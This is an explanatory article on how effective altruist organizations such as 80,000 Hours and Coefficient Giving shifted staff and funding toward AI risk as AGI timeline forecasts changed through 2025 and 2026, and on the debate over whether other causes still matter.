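# How effective altruist organizations shifted toward AI as AGI timelines shortened

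## Effective altruism, its causes and its main organizations

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good, and then try to put them into practice. Philosophers at Oxford University first formalized the idea, starting in about 2009. EA's own introduction, *Effective altruism in depth*, reports that the movement has tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries, with projects that range from malaria nets to research on AI.

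From 2025, several of the movement's central organizations moved staff, attention and money toward the risks of advanced AI because their leaders had come to expect it sooner. The best-known case is 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that turned its effort to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in March 2025. AGI means AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as people, though definitions differ. Some writers prefer "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution, because the term doesn't specify how closely the AI resembles a human mind. A person's or organization's "timelines" are their probabilities for when AGI or transformative AI will arrive.

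Effective altruism (EA) can change direction like this because of how its founders conceived it. In *Effective Altruism*, the philosopher William MacAskill describes EA as a project rather than a set of moral commitments, so the definition doesn't settle which problem comes first. In EA, a cause area is a broad problem that people or funders choose to work on, such as global health, animal welfare or AI risk. A person or organization is cause-impartial if it will work on whichever problem lets it do the most good. A cause-impartial organization can therefore drop most of its cause areas and still claim to have kept its values.

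### How effective altruists compare causes

Effective altruists usually compare causes by scale, neglectedness and tractability. Terrorism has killed about 500,000 people in the last 50 years, while COVID-19 alone killed over 21 million. *Effective altruism in depth* puts American spending at around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism and around $8 billion on preventing pandemics. Pandemics are therefore the larger problem and the more neglected one. Tractability depends on whether useful work remains, and possible measures include stockpiling protective equipment and routinely sequencing waste water.

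Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest grantmaker, created the framework, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives the quantitative version:

- Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved.
- Tractability (80,000 Hours calls it solvability) is the share of the problem solved per percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar or worker represents.

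Multiplying a problem's scale, solvability and neglectedness gives the good done per extra dollar or worker, because the intermediate terms cancel. These quantities vary so widely that 80,000 Hours scores them logarithmically, with two points for each factor of ten, so the scores can be added. A problem that attracts $100 million a year gets 6 points for neglectedness, while one that attracts $100 billion gets 0.

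The weakest part of the 80,000 Hours scoring system is its measure of scale. It gives the same 14 points to cutting the risk of human extinction by 1% as to eliminating extreme poverty, and 80,000 Hours describes trade-offs of this kind as extremely uncertain. A reader who thought the extinction figure a hundred times too generous would subtract four points. In 2016, *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* ranked risks from AI first of ten areas and developing-world health last, at more than a thousand times less promising, so AI would still have been at least ten times ahead after that discount. Someone who gave no weight to future generations would have to redo the whole calculation, because 80,000 Hours takes the long-run view when it assesses scale. It also warns that narrowly defined problems tend to score better than broad ones, so "malaria" will look better than "global health",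 and that tractability is usually the hardest factor to score.

### The organizations and who pays for them

80,000 Hours offers articles, a podcast, a job board and one-to-one calls to steer people into careers that do more good. In 2024 it had about 37 full-time-equivalent staff, spent $10.4 million, received 9,444 applications for advising calls and held 1,317 (80,000 Hours, 2025). It depends heavily on one donor, Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *Our donors* lists about £45 million in total donations by January 2026, including over £20 million from Coefficient Giving and no more than £2 million from any other donor. The donation ranges listed for the other donors add up to so little that Coefficient Giving probably gave more than half.

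GiveWell looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives, mostly through health programmes in poor countries, and recommends charities to donors. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs to start it in 2007, with $300,000 from former coworkers. It recommends a grant when it estimates that a programme in a particular place clears its funding bar, the minimum cost-effectiveness for a grant. GiveWell's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives an average of around $4,500 per life saved for grants to its top charities in 2022–2024, but cautions that such estimates are very uncertain. Donors have sent more than $2.6 billion to organizations on its advice. Donors who choose to support GiveWell itself cover its running costs, and GiveWell limits each of them to 20% of those costs, a limit that 80,000 Hours would exceed by a wide margin.

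Coefficient Giving grew out of GiveWell. In 2011 Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, set up a foundation called Good Ventures. They wanted to give their fortune away in their lifetimes, according to Open Philanthropy's *About Us*. With GiveWell they began GiveWell Labs, whose staff could investigate any cause anywhere. GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017, and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*. Good Ventures still supplies most of the money. Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts the 2025 total at over $1 billion, of which a little over $200 million came from other donors. Coefficient Giving has long practised what it calls worldview diversification, dividing money among causes that rest on different moral or empirical assumptions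 so that one wrong assumption does not waste all of it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) supports the community by running conferences and an online forum and by helping local groups. Coefficient Giving is also a major funder of CEA, and Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism General Support* (2024) records a single grant of $8.95 million.

Rethink Priorities does research for the rest of the movement. Its staff have worked on the moral weight of different animals, global health and AI policy, and they survey people in EA. Grants, commissioned studies and individual donations fund the work, and Coefficient Giving is again among the larger funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is a grantmaker that gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. A panel of recommenders assesses its applicants, who work mainly on threats to humanity's survival, especially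 AI.

### Why career advice and grants steer a small movement

In the 2024 EA Survey, 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved in effective altruism, a larger share than for any other factor. It also ranked second to personal connections among the largest influences on respondents' ability to do good, named by 34%. People who answer such surveys are presumably more committed than those who don't, but committed people are also the ones who change jobs for a cause.

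80,000 Hours, a charity of 37 people, can change the size of a whole research field by its choice of whom to talk to, which few charities that small can do. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, which means making advanced AI do what its makers intend and keeping it in check. The charity also knows of 142 people who found positions through its job board in 2024, across all causes. If a third of them had gone into alignment and control, they would have enlarged the field by nearly 5% in a year. The effect would be only a percent or two if alignment has a few thousand researchers, as *Effective altruism in depth* estimates, and some of the 142 would have found such work anyway.

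Which of those jobs exist depends on grants. Little money from outside EA goes to field-building, the movement's term for bringing people and organizations into a field through fellowships, courses and career advice. Basnak (2025), who runs Coefficient Giving's programme for effective giving and careers, found that talent programmes struggle to attract it. Her programme serves the global health and wellbeing side, and it began in 2022 with $10 million a year. Its counterpart covers global catastrophic risks (GCR), threats that could kill or disempower a large part of humanity, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war or uncontrolled AI. Coefficient Giving filed the CEA grant under catastrophic risks, along with the $6.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours for general support in October 2024. Together, those two grants exceed the original annual budget of Basnak's programme,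 though they may cover more than a year. So 80,000 Hours, which advised people on every kind of career, and CEA, which ran conferences for every cause, already drew on the catastrophic-risk budget before either had to decide how much to say about AI.

### From global poverty to AI

Effective altruism focused first on global poverty. 80,000 Hours traces its founding to a chart that the philosopher Toby Ord showed to Benjamin Todd, who started the charity with MacAskill. The chart ranked health treatments by the ill health that each dollar prevented. The best were about 10 times as cost-effective as the mean and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Later checks found errors that had inflated the top result, but the best treatments stayed at the top. 80,000 Hours combined these differences with the fact that the world's poorest people are about 20 times poorer than the poor of rich countries,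 and arrived at its headline claim that work on global health could do 100 times as much good as social work at home.

The same reasoning led people to keep looking for better causes, since a hundredfold difference between causes suggested that a still better one might exist. Animal welfare became one of the movement's causes early on. *What is effective altruism?*, an introductory text from the movement's first years, lists the projects then within CEA: two that promoted giving to fight poverty, 80,000 Hours, and one called Effective Animal Activism. It describes all of them as "just our current best guesses".

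The movement next took up future generations as a cause, through the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford. MacAskill helped to coin the word longtermism for the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours illustrates this view by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everyone. The second is about 1% worse if only people alive today count, but vastly worse if everyone who might have lived afterwards counts too, which makes even small reductions in the chance of extinction very valuable. This reasoning had led the charity to write about catastrophic pandemics by 2014. It ranked climate change lower because it considered it very harmful but unlikely to end civilisation.

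In 2016 it made AI its top priority. That year, an artificial neural network mastered the board game Go much sooner than experts had expected, and many AI researchers began to predict human-level AI within their lifetimes. The argument at the time was that if the transition to AGI would shape every later generation and hardly anyone was preparing for it, people should work on it whether it was fifteen or fifty years away.

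### The FTX collapse

Funding seemed to be growing fast enough that effective altruists would not have to choose between causes. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was the movement's most famous example of "earning to give", which means taking a lucrative job in order to donate the proceeds. In 2022 his foundation launched a Future Fund for longtermist projects. That November FTX went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned, and grantees lost money they had been counting on. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paused most new longtermist commitments for some weeks and then raised its bar for funding. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year after the bankruptcy.

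80,000 Hours had received little directly from Bankman-Fried and his trading firm, Alameda Research, at most £500,000 in total and none of it after 2019, but it suffered in other ways. Its chief executive, Howie Lempel, left to run Effective Ventures UK temporarily, the parent charity of both 80,000 Hours and CEA. He decided in October 2023 not to return, and Niel Bowerman took over in January 2024. 80,000 Hours says the interim period made ambitious long-term plans harder. It also revised its career guide to say more about avoiding harm, using Bankman-Fried as a cautionary tale.

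After the FTX affair, the parent charity's trustees decided in November 2023 to make every project an independent body (EV UK, 2024). 80,000 Hours completed its separation on 1 April 2025, within weeks of announcing its new strategy. *Building sustainable momentum*, by CEA's chief executive, Zach, and chief of staff, Oscar, reports moderate falls in engagement with CEA's programmes throughout 2023 and 2024, though it is hard to know how much of this FTX caused. The effect on funding is clearer, as Coefficient Giving's preferences counted for more once the Future Fund was gone.

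### Where things stood at the end of 2024

By then AI had been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list for eight years, but the charity had not organized itself around it. 80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* describes a focus on AI that varied over time and between programmes. The advisers already favoured people interested in AI risk, while the podcast covered all sorts of topics. Timelines had begun to affect some decisions. In 2023 the charity revived a headhunting service that it had paused in 2021, partly because staff now thought transformative AI more likely to come soon. This made work with quick benefits more attractive, and filling a job this year brings benefits sooner than helping a student who will be useful in eight years.

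Coefficient Giving was still spreading its grants widely. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025) reports that the largest grant its global health programme made in 2024 went to clean drinking water, after GiveWell's review of a meta-analysis found that chlorination cuts deaths among children under five by 12%. CEA's new chief executive, Zach, had committed the organization to what he called a principles-first approach. In *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, he wrote that "EA is not AI safety" and said the same of longtermism and effective giving.

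## How these organizations' AGI forecasts changed

A forecast of when AGI will arrive spreads probability over many years, but people usually quote one figure from it. That figure is often the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, but it can also be the chance of arrival before a near date such as 2030. A forecaster could raise the chance of AGI by 2030 from 5% to 20% while keeping a median of 2040. An organization that wants to influence AGI before it arrives would care more about that increase than about the unchanged median. 80,000 Hours and Coefficient Giving have mostly published statements about early arrival, while outside forecasters mostly publish medians.

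### The reasoning models of late 2024

In 2024 many commentators thought AI progress was slowing, because training larger language models seemed to bring smaller gains. Late that year OpenAI released o1 and announced o3, the first "reasoning models". 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which Benjamin Todd first published in March 2025, explains how such models are trained. Developers give a model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a maths puzzle, and have it write out its reasoning. If the answer is right, they adjust the model to reason more like that, then repeat with many more problems. This form of reinforcement learning had mostly failed before 2023 because models made too many errors in their reasoning to reach right answers they could learn from.

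On GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with PhDs in the field can mostly answer, GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing in 2023. The new o1 scored 70%, about the same as the PhDs, and o3 beat them three months later. OpenAI also claimed that o3 solved 25% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard maths problems on which earlier models had solved about 2%. The figure was controversial because OpenAI had helped create the benchmark, though Todd thinks the jump was real. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced many of o1's results with about $1 million of computing for the reinforcement learning, and Todd concluded that richer companies could scale the method up enormously.

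The heads of the leading AI companies became bolder about AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "as soon as 10 years" in autumn 2024, then three to five years in January 2025. Sam Altman said OpenAI now knew how to build AGI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected very powerful systems within two or three years. All three had companies to promote, and Todd thought them too optimistic. But the excitement spread well beyond their companies. Wiblin (2026), who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that he got caught up in it too.

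### "AGI by 2030"

In March 2025, 80,000 Hours gave the prospect of AGI by 2030 as a main reason for its new strategy. It called AGI by that date plausible but "far from guaranteed", and said this was much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier.

Todd's article said that companies were using about four times as much computing power each year to train their models, and that better algorithms made each unit about three times as effective, so effective computing power grew about twelvefold a year. Todd expected this growth to continue until at least 2028 and then run into limits. AI chips were on course to use 4% of American electricity by 2028, and another tenfold increase would take 40%. The research workforce could not keep growing at the same rate either, since OpenAI alone had gone from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000. At some point around 2028–2032,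 he argued, either AI would be good enough to pay for its own growth and do much of the research, or progress would slow considerably.

If this argument is right, the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is highest while the inputs are growing fastest, and it falls afterwards. Someone who accepts the argument can put a lot of probability on AGI arriving before about 2030 and a lot on it arriving decades later, with relatively little in between. Todd at first described only two scenarios, transformative AI by around 2030 or a marked slowdown, and gave them about even odds, though his figure varied between 30% and 80% from day to day. A small change in the odds can move the median of such a forecast by a decade.

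He also set out the case against. Much real work is ill-defined, takes months and offers no quick way to tell whether it went well, so reinforcement learning has little feedback to learn from. A software engineer who spends half the day coding and becomes ten times faster at it gets only about twice as much done. On this view, AI could become superhuman at maths and code and still remain a tool. People who follow AI closely were still arguing about this in late 2026.

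A companion article, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (Todd, 2025), compared groups of forecasters. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 25% chance of AGI by the early 2030s and 50% by 2047. Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, gave 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2031, though their definition of AGI may mix up robotics with thinking. Todd concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility. That June, 80,000 Hours (2025) told its newsletter readers that there was also "a good chance" it would not arrive by then, which is consistent with roughly even odds.

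### Longer forecasts in late 2025

AGI timelines then lengthened through the second half of 2025. In an episode recorded in January 2026 and released that February, Wiblin attributes this to disappointment with the reasoning models. Enthusiasts had hoped training on checkable problems would carry over to messier ones. Models got much better at maths, logic and coding, but still could not reliably book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee at one AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his own timelines, since it removed a route to unexpectedly fast progress.

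The other disappointment was how much computing power the reasoning models needed. Wiblin reported that more than two-thirds of their improvement came from letting them think for longer on each question. Going from no thinking time to a minute was feasible, but the world did not have enough chips to go to ten or a hundred minutes for ordinary uses. Toby Ord estimated that reinforcement learning might use computing power only a millionth as efficiently as the older method of training models to predict text, because the model produces vast numbers of failed attempts and learns only whether each final answer was right.

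The AI Futures Project also corrected the model behind *AI 2027*, its widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The model had left out the tendency for improvements to become harder to find, and adding this made its forecast one to two years later. On Metaculus, the forecast for strong AGI moved from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 a year later. Wiblin said he would be shocked if AI research were fully automatic in 2027, could imagine it in 2028 and found it plausible by 2029 or 2030.

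He was not very confident in his explanation. Each time one way of improving models had run out, companies had found another. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Expectations had fallen much more than measured progress had.

80,000 Hours' strategy page referred to "AGI by 2030" through January 2026 and now refers to AGI "within the next decade", according to a footnote on the page. The organization still considers AGI by 2030 plausible, but it thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, and it gives neither period more than a 50% chance.

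The footnote is consistent with a median either in the early 2030s or after 2035. It would fit a 40% chance of AGI before 2030 and a 45% chance from 2030 to 2035, but it would also fit 20% and 25%. The charity doesn't give its earlier figures either. It had called AGI by 2030 plausible rather than likely, so a reader can't tell how far its estimate for arrival before 2030 had fallen, or whether it had fallen at all. 80,000 Hours now considers AGI more likely to arrive in the early 2030s than before 2030, and it kept its strategy when it changed the date. In July 2026, its *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it* still had a section headed "Why AGI could be here by 2030".

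### Shorter forecasts in 2026

The revision was awkwardly timed, because in December 2025 programmers had begun to report that coding agents, AI systems that carry out long chains of steps toward a goal, could finish substantial projects alone. Many were using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. By the summer, Wiblin was calling his February episode perhaps "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

Wiblin (2026) worked through seven pieces of evidence in a second episode, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July and released in August. One was the time-horizon graph from METR, an organization that measures what AI can do on its own. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans.

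| Evidence | Reason for caution | Effect on Wiblin's timelines |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at an annualized 700% over six months | Anthropic's growth alone, if it continued, would bring its revenue level with world GDP in early 2028 | Shorter |
| Time horizons kept doubling about every four months | METR's tasks are well-specified software work, the kind AI does best | None, since he expected it |
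| Anthropic's Mythos model brought about six months of progress in three | Progress returned to its old pace over the next two months | Shorter |
| Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of its merged code | Coding is only part of AI research, and employees tend to overestimate how much AI helps them | Shorter |
| AI managers struggled to run a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco | Most new cafés with human managers fail too | Longer |
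| An OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry | Maths suits AI, and OpenAI did not say how much computing its attempts took | Unclear |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, found that AI cost about 3% as much as a human on METR's tasks, even as the tasks grew longer | It is one analysis of one benchmark | Shorter |

The Redwood finding led him to withdraw much of what he had said in February about the cost of long thinking. Overall, his timelines shortened by about a year, so he now thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028.

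He still saw a real chance of a slow path lasting until the mid-2030s, so the early part of his forecast had moved more than the late part. He gave four reasons why progress might be slow. Nobody knows how many skills an AI needs before it can improve itself without help. Today's models may lack some crucial ability, such as original insight. It is unclear how much training on checkable tasks improves performance on messy ones. And a shortage of chips might hold back even a company that had automated all its researchers.

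The AI Futures Project had already moved further. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when the "automated coder" will arrive, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an automated coder from handling three-year tasks with 80% reliability to handling one-year tasks, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change was a judgement about what the evidence means, and keeping the old requirement would give a later date. The group's next quarterly update shortened its forecasts only slightly, and the group has since clarified that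 they assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowdown.

In an interview with Qureshi (2026) that May, Todd said he had been shocked to learn, on a February visit to the San Francisco area, that many of the AI forecasters he thought had the best track records gave a 10% chance that AI research would be automated that year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Both figures are second-hand, and Clark works for a company that is trying to automate AI research. A 10% chance within the year barely changes a median forecast, but Todd took it as a serious reason for people to reconsider their careers.

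In September, the head of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking on AI safety and biosecurity made a similar announcement in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), writing that many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive sooner than they had expected, possibly within the next few years. The grantmaker's own timelines had also shortened, largely because of their daily use of AI, rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents and unprecedented revenue growth at the leading AI companies. They gave no median or probability, and stressed that they were uncertain and that most of the work was worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

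Three of these four pieces of evidence also appear in Wiblin's account, so the two organizations' agreement should count for less than two independent judgements would. Both were looking at the same few companies, and the evidence was strongest in coding, which those companies had worked hardest to improve. The fourth, personal use of AI, is hard for anyone else to assess. Coefficient Giving said that a team under Claire Zabel had spent the past year working out what to do if transformative AI came within a few years, while its other AI teams hedged across different timelines. It had therefore set up this team in 2025, the year in which forecasts lengthened.

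### The forecasts as of October 2026

Todd updated his article in October 2026, now putting the chance of AGI by 2035 above 50%. He also gave rough probabilities for three scenarios, assuming no major pause in AI development: 40% for a fast one, in which transformative AI arrives within the next few years, 30% for a medium one, in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% for everything else, including decades of slower change. He was surprised by how quickly AI had improved at maths. In August 2025 he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had already mastered its hardest tier. He also projected that if the leading companies' revenue, then about $100 billion a year, continued to grow as it had, it would reach $10 trillion by around 2030, which he guessed would take something close to AGI.

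Todd gave the fast scenario 40%, whereas in March 2025 he had given transformative AI by around 2030 about even odds. A third scenario had taken some of the probability, and he said his figures could easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. The article's definition of AGI had also become stricter, changing from systems that match people at most knowledge work to a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than people. That change alone would push a date back.

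Todd's figures also seem to conflict with the strategy page, since he gives more probability to the next few years than to the early 2030s and the page's forecast is the reverse. This is probably mostly because his scenarios concern transformative AI, while the page concerns AGI. 80,000 Hours cites forecasters who expect an automated coder around 2027–2030 and AI that beats human experts at almost everything one to three years later. If they are right, AI could start to transform research before 2030 but not count as AGI until after 2030.

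Median forecasts outside the movement are mostly later. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. That was about a year earlier than in January 2026 but more than a year later than at the start of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), reported much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

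Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and an AI could automate much of research long before it met that standard. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. Even so, the panel's median of 2050 reflects a real disagreement with Kokotajlo, whose own median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks moved about a year and a half earlier in early 2026. A panel with a median that late could still see a 10% chance of AGI by the early 2030s, and 80,000 Hours regards anything below 10% before 2030 as clearly overconfident.

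## The argument from shorter timelines to moving staff and money

An organization that expects AGI sooner still needs several other beliefs before it has a reason to move its staff. 80,000 Hours (2025) gave most of them when it announced its AGI strategy. The full argument has five premises:

1. AGI may arrive soon.
2. The risks from AGI are large.
3. People can influence AGI now, in a window that will close as laws and norms settle.
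4. Few people are working on it.
5. Work that pays off late loses value, because AGI may arrive first and change or remove the problem.

If all this is true, an organization trying to do the most good should move staff and money to AI risk now. It should also favour work with a short payoff horizon, meaning a short time between starting the work and getting its benefit. 80,000 Hours suggested that people in any cause consider shortening their payoff horizons or changing their plans to allow for transformative AI.

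Timelines are forecasts of when AGI will arrive, so they directly affect how much late work is worth. They also affect the window for shaping AI policy, though less directly, since governments could settle the rules for AI years before AGI or keep rewriting them for years afterwards. They have much less to do with the size of the risks or the number of people working on them. Someone who expects AGI to be harmless has no more reason to worry if it comes in 2030 than in 2060, and the field has the same number of workers today whatever anyone forecasts.

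The timing of AGI and the level of risk are not entirely separate. A field of 1,000 people that grows by 25% a year will have about 3,000 after five years and 28,000 after fifteen, which means far fewer people would be ready for an early AGI. Less preparation probably means more risk. Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a blog post on AI risk, goes further, arguing that people who disagree about the level of risk are still mostly disagreeing about timelines. But shorter timelines may not mean more risk. A commenter on the 80,000 Hours announcement, who posts as zdgroff, thought there was evidence both for an earlier AGI and for a slower takeoff, meaning a slower climb from human-level AI to something far beyond it, and did not think it obvious whether the case for AGI as a threat to humanity's survival had become stronger or weaker.

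80,000 Hours had ranked AI first since 2016, so it already believed that the risks were large and that few people were working on them. Those beliefs were enough to put AI at the top of a list of causes, but shorter timelines gave it a reason to stop working on the others. If it came to expect AGI twenty years later, it could still rank AI first but would have much less reason to neglect other causes.

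### How much value late work loses

In a hypothetical example, a funder can afford one of two projects, which cost the same. Project A produces 1 unit of good after one year, and Project B produces 2 units after eight years. Under long timelines, the chance that AGI has not arrived is 95% after one year and 85% after eight. Under short timelines, those chances are 90% and 40%.

| Assumptions | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
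|---|---|---|
| Long timelines, and a project is worthless if AGI comes first | 0.95 | 1.70 |
| Short timelines, and a project is worthless if AGI comes first | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Short timelines, and a project keeps half its value if AGI comes first | 0.95 | 1.40 |

Shorter timelines make B slightly worse than A instead of clearly better, assuming a project is worth nothing if AGI comes first. If a project instead keeps a share *s* of its value, A is worth 0.90 + 0.10*s* under short timelines and B is worth 2 × (0.40 + 0.60*s*). The two are equal when *s* is about 9%. A funder who thinks that more than a tenth of the slow project's value would survive AGI should still choose it, even with a 60% chance that AGI arrives first.

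The result also depends on which forecast the funder believes. If nothing survives AGI and A is still worth 0.90, B is worth less than A only when the chance of AGI within eight years is above 55%. Todd's estimate of more than 50% by 2035 would make the two projects about equal in value. Toby Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance in the next five years, with a median of 2038. That probably means about a one in three chance within eight years, in which case B is worth much more than A.

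In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) applied this kind of calculation to his own work. After his book *The Precipice* came out, he thought AGI was too close for him to write another, because it takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish a book and for people to read it. He later realized that a one in five chance of being too late still left 80% of the expected value. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it will remain their best option about half the time after allowing for AI, because people's best options are often several times better than their second-best.

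People working on other causes have made similar estimates. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World*, a post from early 2025, urged people in every cause to ask whether their projects would survive a transformation by AI. One commenter on the post estimated that the Shrimp Welfare Project, which promotes the stunning of shrimp before slaughter, would keep about half its cost-effectiveness even if the world were certain to end in ten years. A first-year university student, who gave transformative AI a 25% chance by 2040, decided to bet on AGI arriving late and accept losing a quarter of his expected impact, because he didn't think he could do anything useful about AI within five years.

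Some slow work may also be useful to AI systems. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that a half-finished alignment research agenda gives later AI systems something to continue, and that without it people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. An unfinished book or half-built organization is less useful to an AI, so the share of value that unfinished work keeps will vary a great deal between projects.

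Neither project in the example is tied to a particular cause. Insecticide-treated bednets last about three years, so a grant for them would lose its value only if AGI were very close. Founding a new field of AI governance takes much longer. If late payoffs were the only consideration, shorter timelines would favour bednets over much AI work. The reasons to prefer AI must therefore come from the size of the risks, the shortage of workers and the limited time to influence AI.

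### Do short timelines make other causes useless?

Some people in the movement go further and say AGI is so close that other work is useless, or nearly so. Two researchers at Rethink Priorities kept hearing this at an EA conference in the San Francisco Bay Area. They also heard potential funders doubt whether projects outside AI were still worth paying for. In July 2025 they published a reply to three versions of the claim.

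In the optimistic version of the argument, aligned AI will solve the problems, and nobody will need malaria charities once it has eradicated malaria. The researchers answered that the charities would do a lot of good in the meantime, even if this takes only five years. They also doubted that intelligence is the main thing missing. Drugs for HIV already exist, but political changes in the United States took away much of the money and infrastructure for delivering them, a loss estimated to cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030. They suggested asking how many things must go right for a project to succeed, including in politics, culture and the economy, and whether AI would help with each.

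They also suggested asking whether the project's opponents would have AI too. No industry wants malaria to continue, so AI should mostly help there. Meat companies will use AI to make factory farming cheaper and to defend it. An AI that does what most people want may not end factory farming either, since most people buy its products. Finally, anyone who trusts future AI to solve every other problem should expect it to solve AI safety as well, which would make today's safety work just as pointless.

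A commenter thought the researchers were too pessimistic about how quickly AI could replace factory farms. If AI designed a much cheaper way to make meat substitutes, investors could build many plants at once, perhaps within a couple of years. One of the researchers agreed that the time needed to build factories was a weak part of their case, and said the real obstacle was laws and habits that might keep people from switching. Their argument about factory farming therefore depends mostly on a prediction about consumers, which they admitted they were unsure of.

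The pessimistic version is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. The researchers replied that a nuclear war would also make most other work pointless, but people don't conclude that everyone should work on preventing one. They cited *The Precipice*, in which Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 1,000 from nuclear weapons and 1 in 10 from AI. These figures make AI a hundred times more dangerous, but they also leave a nine in ten chance that AI causes no such catastrophe and other work still matters. The risk from AI therefore reduces a project's expected value by at most a tenth, and by less if the project pays off early. Someone would have to think catastrophe very likely, and soon, for this version to rule out much other work.

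The remaining version of the argument is that AI will change the world so much that today's plans will be obsolete, so people should save their resources and wait. The researchers replied that some knowledge will last, such as whether chickens can suffer, and that a cause that stops work for several years will lose its experts. They also argued that if nobody knows whether AI will help or hinder a plan, the possibilities may cancel out and leave it the best available. This last reply is the weakest, because a plan that depends on a particular law, company or supply chain has more ways to fail than to improve when the world changes. But they were right that the same problem would also count against much current AI work, which deals with models and institutions that may not last.

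All three versions assume that the value of the future depends on one event. The researchers think AI will more likely change the world through many events spread over years, leaving time for other work to matter. They pointed out that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would have died out, returned to barbarism or united under a single government by the end of the century. They also questioned whether work on AI is the only way to make the transition go well. Countries that cooperate on detecting pandemics, for example, build habits and institutions that could help in an AI crisis. And some AI safety work may do harm, since people worried about AI have helped to found and fund companies that sped up its development.

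In the most important reply, a commenter argued that the researchers had answered the wrong argument, because other causes can keep all their value and still deserve less money if work on AI is worth far more. The researchers had deliberately left out this comparison because estimating the value of whole causes was too big a job for one paper, but they gave examples of work outside AI that could become more valuable, such as controls on the ingredients of biological weapons if AI makes the knowledge easier to get. The commenter thought such cases would be rare, and that a project that looked good before anyone considered AI would seldom look much better afterwards.

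Another commenter proposed a middle position, in which transformative AI cuts the value of other causes by 50–90%. In the worked example, a slow project that kept half its value would stay well ahead of the fast project under short timelines, and one that kept a tenth would be about level with it. But the commenter was comparing other causes with AI work, and even a modest loss could justify moving a lot of money if AI work was already nearly as good.

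Cody, an 80,000 Hours staff member, wrote in the comments on its announcement that it was "incredibly valuable" for work on existing suffering to continue, but that the charity's next efforts would do the most good on AI. The Rethink Priorities paper is a good answer to people who think AGI makes bednets pointless, but 80,000 Hours did not make that claim, so the paper does much less to challenge its decision.

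### Does putting AI first require longtermism?

Whether AI work is worth more than the best alternatives depends on whose lives count. The commenter zdgroff argued that ranking threats to humanity's survival above everything else seems to require longtermism, and perhaps "fanatical" views. In moral philosophy, fanaticism means letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide what one should do. He thought central EA organizations should give some weight to causes like factory farming that don't depend on such views.

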